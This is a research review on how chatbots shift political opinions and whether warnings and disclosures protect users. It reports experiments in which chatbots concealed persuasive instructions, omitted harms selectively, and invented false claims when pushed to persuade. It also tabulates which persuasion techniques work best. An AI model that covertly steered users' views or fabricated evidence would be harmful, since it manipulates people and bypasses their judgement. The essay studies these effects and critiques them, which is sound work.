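A warning about the speaker is much simpler than a set of rebuttals, because nobody has to predict which arguments will come up. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a paragraph explaining that large language models make unintentional mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The paragraph added that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The other participants went straight to the chatbot.

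In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told the model to argue against each person's starting position on denser housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. For people who started near the middle of the 0–100 scale, they chose at random whether the model argued for or against denser housing. The outcome combined answers to four questions about housing with a choice between two charities to receive $100. The warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

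In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's xAI, about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. This time a third group read the general warning plus a statement of which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50. Both estimates are close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. People apparently didn't need to know which way the chatbot would argue to be on their guard.

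Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments and found that the warnings cut the shift by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. "About half" is a fair summary, but it depends on how the results are combined. When they pooled points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two results probably differ because the averages give different weight to the two experiments, whose unwarned groups moved by very different amounts.

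Half may also be too low. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. Because the chatbots mostly pushed people away from their starting position, this drift looks like persuasion. It affects warned and unwarned people equally, so the comparison between them is sound. But a warning can't remove the drift, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

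The researchers also asked how much participants trusted generative AI in general, before and after the conversation. The warning lowered this trust by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.35 points to a gain of 0.69, so any immediate loss of trust was probably small. Repeating the warning every day might have a different effect.

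### Saying "this is an AI" compared with saying what it is for

Orchinik and Rand warned people about the motives behind a chatbot. European law currently requires less. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on August 2, 2026, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this kind of notice protects anyone from persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Each of 1,500 adults in the UK rated one of 60 policy proposals, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal. All participants were told that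 the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign that promoted the policy.

The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments. There were three versions:

| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated content" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

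The label filled a card that participants had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated it throughout the conversation. Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but it made no meaningful difference to their opinions. The analysis ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The simplest explanation is that people already knew the information on the label. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

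The third notice used the same card and label but added the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". It also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted the chatbot's main instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. Compared with no notice, this reduced the shift by 6.8 points (0.25 SD) after statistical adjustment. The estimated effect was a reduction for each of the 60 policies.

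Participants who had read the instructions said that they argued back more in their heads and looked harder for flaws. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They weren't significantly angrier and didn't hurry to leave, writing slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. But they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Honest disclosure would therefore hurt a campaign, which would give a dishonest one a reason to leave something out.

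Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that rules for persuasive chatbots should cover what a system is trying to do as well as what it is. They see a possible model in the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, although it does not cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to identify political adverts, name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding disclosure of intent to the AI Act's notice, and they want auditors to be able to check that disclosure because the public has to rely on whatever the operator reports.

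The results may not apply to AI labels in other settings. A reader who comes across an article or video in a social media feed may not know that a model produced it, so a label could tell them something new. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier study had found fairly large persuasion effects, and used a prompt that had worked especially well. The third notice combined the goal, the method and the order to hide it, so the experiment can't show which of these made people wary.

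### Would a warning also make people resist accurate information?

Both teams built chatbots to change people's minds. An ordinary assistant that receives the minimum wage question usually has no such instruction. If its default answer leans one way because of its training, no hidden order exists for a card to quote, and its developer may not know about the lean. Telling users that it has orders to change their opinion would simply be false. (Telling them that a model has a partisan slant is a different kind of notice.)

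Disclosure fits better when a business or campaign sets up an assistant with political instructions, because the operator knows what the instructions are and the user can't see them. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's could appear anywhere, but neither experiment tested one on an assistant that was trying to be balanced. Such a warning might help users notice a one-sided choice of facts, but it might also make them suspect a fair answer, especially one that includes a fact their own side dislikes.

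Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts, evidence and expert opinion, and their notice roughly halved its total effect on opinions. That could mean people discounted only the weak evidence, or all of it, including whatever was accurate. General trust in AI stayed stable in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but this doesn't settle the question, because a person can trust AI as much as before and still ignore what one chatbot tells them about housing.

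Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can protect people from manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI. Using the signal detection approach, researchers could have a chatbot make some accurate and some misleading claims about a policy, show a warning to a random half of the users, and then ask everyone which claims they believe. A good warning would lower belief in the misleading claims and leave belief in the accurate ones roughly unchanged.

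## How far can a chatbot change political opinions?

In the experiments on warnings, researchers told a chatbot to persuade people they had recruited to talk to it. Most research on chatbots and political opinion uses this design, which shows the effects of persuasive conversations. It can't show how often such conversations start, or how an assistant affects opinions when its operator only wants it to be helpful.

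### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns, or about nine minutes.

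The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with it. A month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift remained.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message moved them by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A user who asks one question and reads one answer may therefore get most of the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the extra effect of conversation is less certain than the effect of a single message.

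Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
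| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each user added less than a point (last row), even when the model knew a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and details such as age and party. This is surprising, because many people worry about chatbots tailoring political arguments in this way. The method in the second row made a small open model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

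In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change opinions about candidates. They ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

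*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot that discussed Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of campaign adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards him by 1.5 points according to Waldron, but by 2.3 according to Science in Poland. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

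Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Gain in share intending to vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
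| Poland (first round) | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland (first round) | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so one chatbot alone had a smaller effect. The pro-Carney chatbot, for example, raised support for him by 5 points over the conversation. In the US, part of the gain came from people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote at all. David Rand, a senior author on both this paper and the UK one, cautioned in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

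About a third of the US effect remained more than a month later. But a referee for the paper, originally titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Distraction and cynicism could make the effect smaller in a real campaign.

### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots eight different persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and encouraging people to talk about their own experiences. The plainest strategy, providing a lot of facts and evidence, was the most effective. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. O'Keefe and Hoeken similarly found in their review of human persuaders that giving more evidence was one of the few choices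 that reliably helped.

The slope of 0.3 is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by telling some chatbots not to use facts. In Canada, talking to a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told not to use facts. This instruction made no significant difference to vote choice for Mark Carney or either Polish candidate, so the evidence from voting intentions is mixed.

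Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to assess 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They checked the model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information. It then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Telling it to use information therefore gave users around 15 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 true and about 2 false under other instructions.

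Rand suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of real ones and starts making them up. But the false claims don't seem to make it more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

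If chatbots persuade mainly through the number of relevant claims they make, a chatbot that never made a factual error could still change people's opinions substantially by choosing true claims that favour one side. Fact-checking would not prevent this because, as Rand told Waldron, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning one. The researchers confirmed the pattern with politically balanced groups of ordinary people, so it is less likely to be the result of biased fact-checking.

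### Which models persuade most?

The models in those experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven mostly newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The two topics were whether the US federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

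In the first experiment, a chatbot that argued against the $15 minimum wage increased the share of people who did not support it by 13.6 percentage points on average. A campaign advert making the same case had an estimated effect of 5.9 points. The researchers took that estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their participants, because a technical fault had replaced their own video with a blank page. On college fees, where the video worked, the chatbots shifted opinion by 20.3 points and the advert by 13.5.

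The comparison with adverts is uneven because the chatbot had more time and could answer objections. The adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and the user wrote 68. It may be fairer to compare the chatbot with a campaign volunteer who talks to a voter on the doorstep for ten minutes, though few campaigns could send a volunteer to every voter.

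Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments and xAI's Grok was the least, but the differences were modest. For college fees in the first experiment, gains ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, and for the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Grok.

Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction that had worked best in the UK, which was to provide facts and evidence. This time it gave no overall advantage. In the first experiment, it helped three of the four models slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. One possible reason is that newer models already fill their arguments with facts, so asking for more only makes the arguments tedious.

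### From opinions to actions

Signing a real petition is stronger evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind, which people may do because the researcher seems to want it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

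People who had the persuasive conversation with a chatbot were more likely to sign the petition than those who discussed a neutral topic with one, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only about 4 points on a 0–100 scale (0.15 standard deviations).

The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. They raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies. Each experiment compared only a few versions (15 in the first and 8 in the second), so they could have missed a moderate link between the two outcomes.

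An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and signatures diverge. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A person who already agrees has little to learn from more arguments, but may need a prompt to act. An assistant that gives a balanced explanation of a petition and then eagerly offers to open the signing page could therefore still favour one side.

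### Slant without an order to persuade

A model's default answers can lean towards one side even when nobody has asked it to persuade. In 2024, Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The researchers did not ask the models to support anyone, but after five exchanges the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The result is an early warning, but it may not apply to today's assistants because newer models have replaced all three. Some of the change could also have had other causes, since the study compared the same voters before and after the conversation.

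Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divide up a city budget, with help from a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. People are easier to influence on unfamiliar topics, so the effect would probably be smaller on a question like abortion.

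A summary can have a similar effect without any conversation. In an experiment with 1,912 people, those who read a model's default summaries of historical events then expressed somewhat more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia's accounts. This is closer to how people encounter slant in practice, because someone looking up a strike or a protest has little reason to expect an argument.

Each of these studies exposed people to political material and measured their opinions soon afterwards, so none could show how much an assistant influences the political opinions of someone who uses it for weeks, mostly for other things.

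### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how far a chatbot could change political opinions. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In all, 4,423 people enrolled. Participants could use either DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and import their preferences from an assistant they already used.

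After four weeks of getting used to the app, 3,160 active users entered the main experiment. It concerned universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. They then randomly assigned people to three groups for eight weeks, from August 5 to September 28, 2026:

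- For 1,422 people, the app had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI.
- For 1,106 people, the app had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary app, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to raise UBI at most once in a conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the subject came up naturally. If a second model judged that a closing paragraph about UBI seemed forced, the app deleted it before the user saw it. Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

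| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 SD |
| Shift in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument about UBI | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

The open conversation shifted opinions roughly ten times as much as two months of hidden argument did. The effect of the hidden argument was barely statistically significant, and the one-percentage-point shift in support for the payments was not significant. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no effect.

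Users whose app had the hidden instruction were more likely than users of the ordinary app to feel that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it was biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the other users and trusted the app as much.

### Why the results differ so much

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people, because it raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-argument group had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% still had not seen a mention of UBI.

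Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the effect by the difference that the instruction made to people's chances of hearing the intended argument at least once:

0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is the estimated effect on people who heard the argument because of the instruction, assuming the instruction changed nobody else's opinion. It is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't fully explain the difference.

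Timing accounts for some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but users could have heard a passing remark about UBI several weeks before the survey. Among users who had an opportunity to hear about UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14 SD. These users were not a random group, but the larger effect is consistent with forgetting.

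That leaves a gap between 0.14 and 0.36 SD. The open conversation contained about four times as many words about UBI, and discussing it was the users' only task. Someone who wants help with a household budget may skim over a sentence on UBI. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for these brief remarks saw the intended argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

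As a rough guide, rarity, delay and a weaker message each cut the effect by half or a little more, and together they account for the tenfold difference. Each factor's true share could be quite different, because only the assignment to groups was random.

The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources. But people have firmer opinions on most prominent political issues than on UBI, participants knew they might see persuasive material, and a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. The first effect was so small that the team cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so we don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If it faded as quickly as in the UK, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would have remained after a month, about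 four times the hidden effect.

### When the user asks the question

The 0.034 SD figure is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks an assistant about the minimum wage. That user raised the topic, is paying attention, and may read several paragraphs about it, so the conditions are closer to those of the open conversation.

An earlier test by Velez and colleagues comes closer still, because it compared a slanted answer with a balanced one, while most persuasion experiments compare an argument with no argument. In July, they paid the same pool of users as in the UBI experiment to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half of the users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the others, it was instructed to give the benefits and harms roughly equal weight.

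People who got the favourable account were 0.168 SD more positive about social media than those who got the balanced one, again about 4 points out of 100. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The researchers had not preregistered this test, and social media is a less partisan subject than most. Still, this is the best available estimate of how much users' opinions change when an assistant presents one side instead of both.

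Real users might change their opinions less than study participants. Nobody pays them to continue the conversation, and Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and have attitudes that are hard to change. A default answer with a slight political lean would also be milder than one from a chatbot instructed to leave out the harms.

Few chatbot conversations are political. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. In Velez and colleagues' own app, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% were about immigration.

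An assistant that changes opinions in only a small percentage of a very large number of conversations still influences many people. Rival campaigns both advertise, and their effects partly cancel out. If a popular assistant leans the same way on a question for everyone who asks, the assistant itself presents no opposing case to offset that lean, and even a small shift per person could matter in a close vote.

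### Persuasion and manipulation

A person isn't necessarily wronged when they change their mind about the minimum wage after learning how many workers in their state earn less than $15 an hour. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's judgement, whereas persuasion by good reasons works through it, by offering true and relevant reasons that fairly represent what is known and that the person can examine and reject. Philosophers disagree about exactly where to separate the two, but these experiments contain some fairly clear cases.

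One is the omission of facts. The instruction to favour social media told the chatbot not to volunteer harms or risks, and to search for studies that had found benefits. The chatbot could have followed it without making a false statement, but users who wanted to know about the effects of social media couldn't tell that the harms were missing. Afterwards they were less likely than the balanced group to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Their new belief may even have been more accurate, since the researchers' balanced instruction described the evidence as mixed. That wouldn't excuse the method, because users would have reached a true belief by luck rather than by weighing the evidence. The same selection would be unobjectionable in a debate speech, where the user has asked for one side.

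False claims damage a person's judgement more directly, because the person then reasons from wrong information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive features they had tested. Conversations in those conditions contained about 22 checkable claims, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. The chatbot made these errors without being told to lie. An ordinary assistant that gets a figure on job losses wrong has made a mistake, but an operator who pushes a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, knowing that it will invent evidence, is manipulating its users.

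The UBI experiment is an example of a hidden purpose, because the chatbot concealed its instructions to push the user in one direction. Each remark about basic income may have been a reasonable argument, and a user might have welcomed it from someone who was open about supporting the policy. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments, in contrast, knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them and could be on their guard, as could people who read the fullest notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

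A political lean that comes from training is harder to classify. If nobody intended it, nobody is manipulating the reader. But when an answer about the minimum wage gives only the case for $15, the reader misses the same facts whether or not someone ordered the omission.

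## What happens to people's opinions when they read both sides?

An answer that also gives the case against $15 restores those missing facts, but it won't necessarily bring supporters and opponents closer. For decades, many researchers expected it to push them further apart, because each camp would accept the half it liked and pick holes in the other.

### The death penalty experiment

Much of this worry comes from one experiment on capital punishment, which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student first read a card with the result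 and rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and some criticisms of them, judged its quality and rated their change of view again.

The students rated a study's quality higher when its conclusion matched their own view. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence that fits one's view and scrutinising evidence that doesn't. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it, so the evidence had apparently polarised them.

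When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported that their opinions shifted toward the side it supported. They began to reject results they disliked after reading the study's methods and criticisms of it. An assistant that attaches caveats to every study it cites may give readers similar reasons to dismiss the ones they dislike.

The experiment had two weaknesses. The students reported their own change of opinion, which is hard to do accurately. Someone who strongly supports the death penalty may use the question to restate that support rather than report a change. The experiment also had no comparison group that read something else, so the researchers couldn't tell what effect the mixed evidence had.

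Later studies confirmed the bias more clearly than the polarisation. Across four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and they found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported how their own opinions had changed. But replications that measured opinions before and after the evidence did not find that the two groups had moved apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, reports that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. Kuhn and Lao distinguish it from cases where people who start out neutral form a moderate opinion, as when someone who has never thought about the minimum wage comes to lean slightly one way.

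### Both sides can move the same way

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, used random assignment to test the worry properly. They defined the effect of information on a person like this:

effect = opinion after the information − opinion the same person would have had without it

A person shows backlash if information in favour of a policy lowers their support for it, or information against the policy raises their support. Nobody can observe the same person's opinion both with and without the information, so Guess and Coppock compared randomly assigned groups, separately for people who had started as supporters and as opponents.

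One of the three experiments was about the US minimum wage. Participants were recruited online, and each watched two videos. Some saw two videos in favour of raising the minimum wage, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. A placebo group watched videos about routine requirements of state wage laws. The table combines the four pairings that had one video from each side.

| Videos | People | Support for an increase (1–7) | Preferred minimum wage |
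|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 93 | 5.34 | $9.23 |
| Two against | 162 | 4.77 | $8.67 |
| One on each side | 721 | 5.01 | $9.63 |
| Two in favour | 193 | 5.59 | $10.93 |

The one-sided pairs moved people in the intended direction, and the mixed pairs had effects in between. After adjustment for people's earlier opinions and other characteristics, watching both sides raised the preferred wage by about 60 cents among opponents of an increase, 46 cents among moderates and 49 cents among supporters, compared with the placebo. The estimate for moderates is less certain. The three groups did not become more favourable to an increase on the seven-point scale. Guess and Coppock point out that some videos mentioned specific wages, which could have influenced the amounts people typed in.

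Two results fit the old worry a little better. Opponents who watched both sides were 0.70 points less favourable to an increase than opponents in the placebo group, although adjustment halved the gap, and what remained could be due to chance. Opinions were also more spread out after one of the four mixed pairs, the one with the two older presenters. Backlash would increase the spread, but so would a video that persuaded some people much more than others.

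Another experiment reused the capital punishment materials with 686 people (the count given in the *Errata*, which corrects no conclusions). It randomly assigned them to read either one study on each side or two inconclusive studies. Those who read the mixed evidence believed more strongly than the others that the death penalty deters crime, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, though only the difference among opponents was statistically significant. But when people who had read the mixed evidence reported how their own belief had changed, their answers suggested dramatic polarisation. Supporters said they had moved 2.76 points towards deterrence, and opponents 3.46 points away from it.

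These people had judged the studies in the same biased way as the Stanford students. Biased assimilation therefore doesn't have to polarise readers, because they can call a study poor and still give it some weight.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information. The 2,122 participants in the third experiment, on gun control, barely changed their policy preferences. The researchers ran it days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when most people had probably already heard the arguments. These averages could still hide backlash in particular individuals. But Coppock (2016) reached a similar conclusion from 20 survey experiments, summed up in the paper's title, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*. "Homogeneous" means that different kinds of people respond in much the same way.

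### Equal space, unequal arguments

If supporters and opponents both respond to arguments, the quality of each side's arguments matters. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in 2007 in experiments on competitive framing. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration over others. For one topic, a proposal to limit urban growth, they first had a separate group of people rate the strength of possible frames. This group rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the limits, economic cost as a strong argument against them, and strengthening the community as a weak argument for them.

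Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people's opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong frame had more influence, even if the weak one was repeated. Sometimes the weak frame pushed people away from the side it supported. Most framing studies show people a single frame, which makes frames look more powerful than they are in a real argument. Even so, *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, describes the effects as limited.

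Here is a minimum wage answer with one sentence for each side:

> Supporters point out that someone who works full time at the federal minimum of $7.25 earns about $15,000 a year before tax. Opponents feel that the government should stay out of these things.

The two sentences are close in length and neither is false, but only the supporters' sentence gives a reason an undecided reader could use. A better second sentence would say that $15 is more than double the current federal minimum, and that employers in low-wage towns would have to absorb most of that jump. An answer that gives both sides equal space but argues one of them poorly is not neutral. It may be worse for that side than being left out, because readers come away thinking they have heard its case.

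Chong and Druckman's participants read short texts by advocates, whereas an assistant writes both sides itself, so an advocate whose best argument is missing has no chance to object. A developer could follow the study's procedure and ask people to rate the arguments before using them. But the developer shouldn't force the two sides to be equally persuasive, because if the evidence on a factual point is lopsided, that would require weakening the better case.

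### What people learn from a chatbot

The experiments so far used texts and videos. Chatbot studies have mostly measured other outcomes, of which knowledge is the best studied. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the British trials that AISI summarised. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements on four topics, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

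Doing research widened the gap between people's belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Two methods usually count as equivalent only if the whole interval falls within the negligible range, and this one does not. The best estimate is therefore a negligible difference, but a chatbot advantage half as large as the benefit of research itself remains possible. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

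In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to agree with users or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction changed the results. Other persuasion experiments found large effects, possibly because their designs differed. In this trial, if the chatbot pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it, the two effects could cancel in the average.

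The researchers also found that people agreed more with progressive statements about a political topic, and less with conservative ones, after researching it. This shift was about as large with a search engine as with a chatbot. It could reflect the evidence on the four topics, the sources that are easiest to find, or the statements the researchers chose. A measure of "extremism" didn't change, but the name is misleading because it counted people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, which is a change of position. It also placed the midpoint of a 1–7 scale at 3.5 instead of 4.

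Other evidence on knowledge is self-reported, like Lord and colleagues' evidence on opinions. Users of a chatbot version of Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties, gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) found that people who already used chatbots daily were more likely to report a larger gain, which may be because they learned more or just because they like chatbots.

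### Balanced, opposing and agreeing chatbots

Very few experiments have randomly assigned people to balanced or one-sided chatbot answers. Velez and colleagues ran one on social media, and Fisher and colleagues included a neutral chatbot alongside slanted ones. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison, but it was small, with 83 students. Each student said whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, then discussed the question with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The balanced chatbot answered each point with one argument for the student's view and one against. The opposing chatbot always disagreed, and the reinforcing chatbot always agreed.

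| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed more minds than the balanced one, but the groups were so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 53 percentage points. It also changed more minds than the reinforcing chatbot, though that difference was not statistically significant. People trusted the opposing chatbot less than either of the others.

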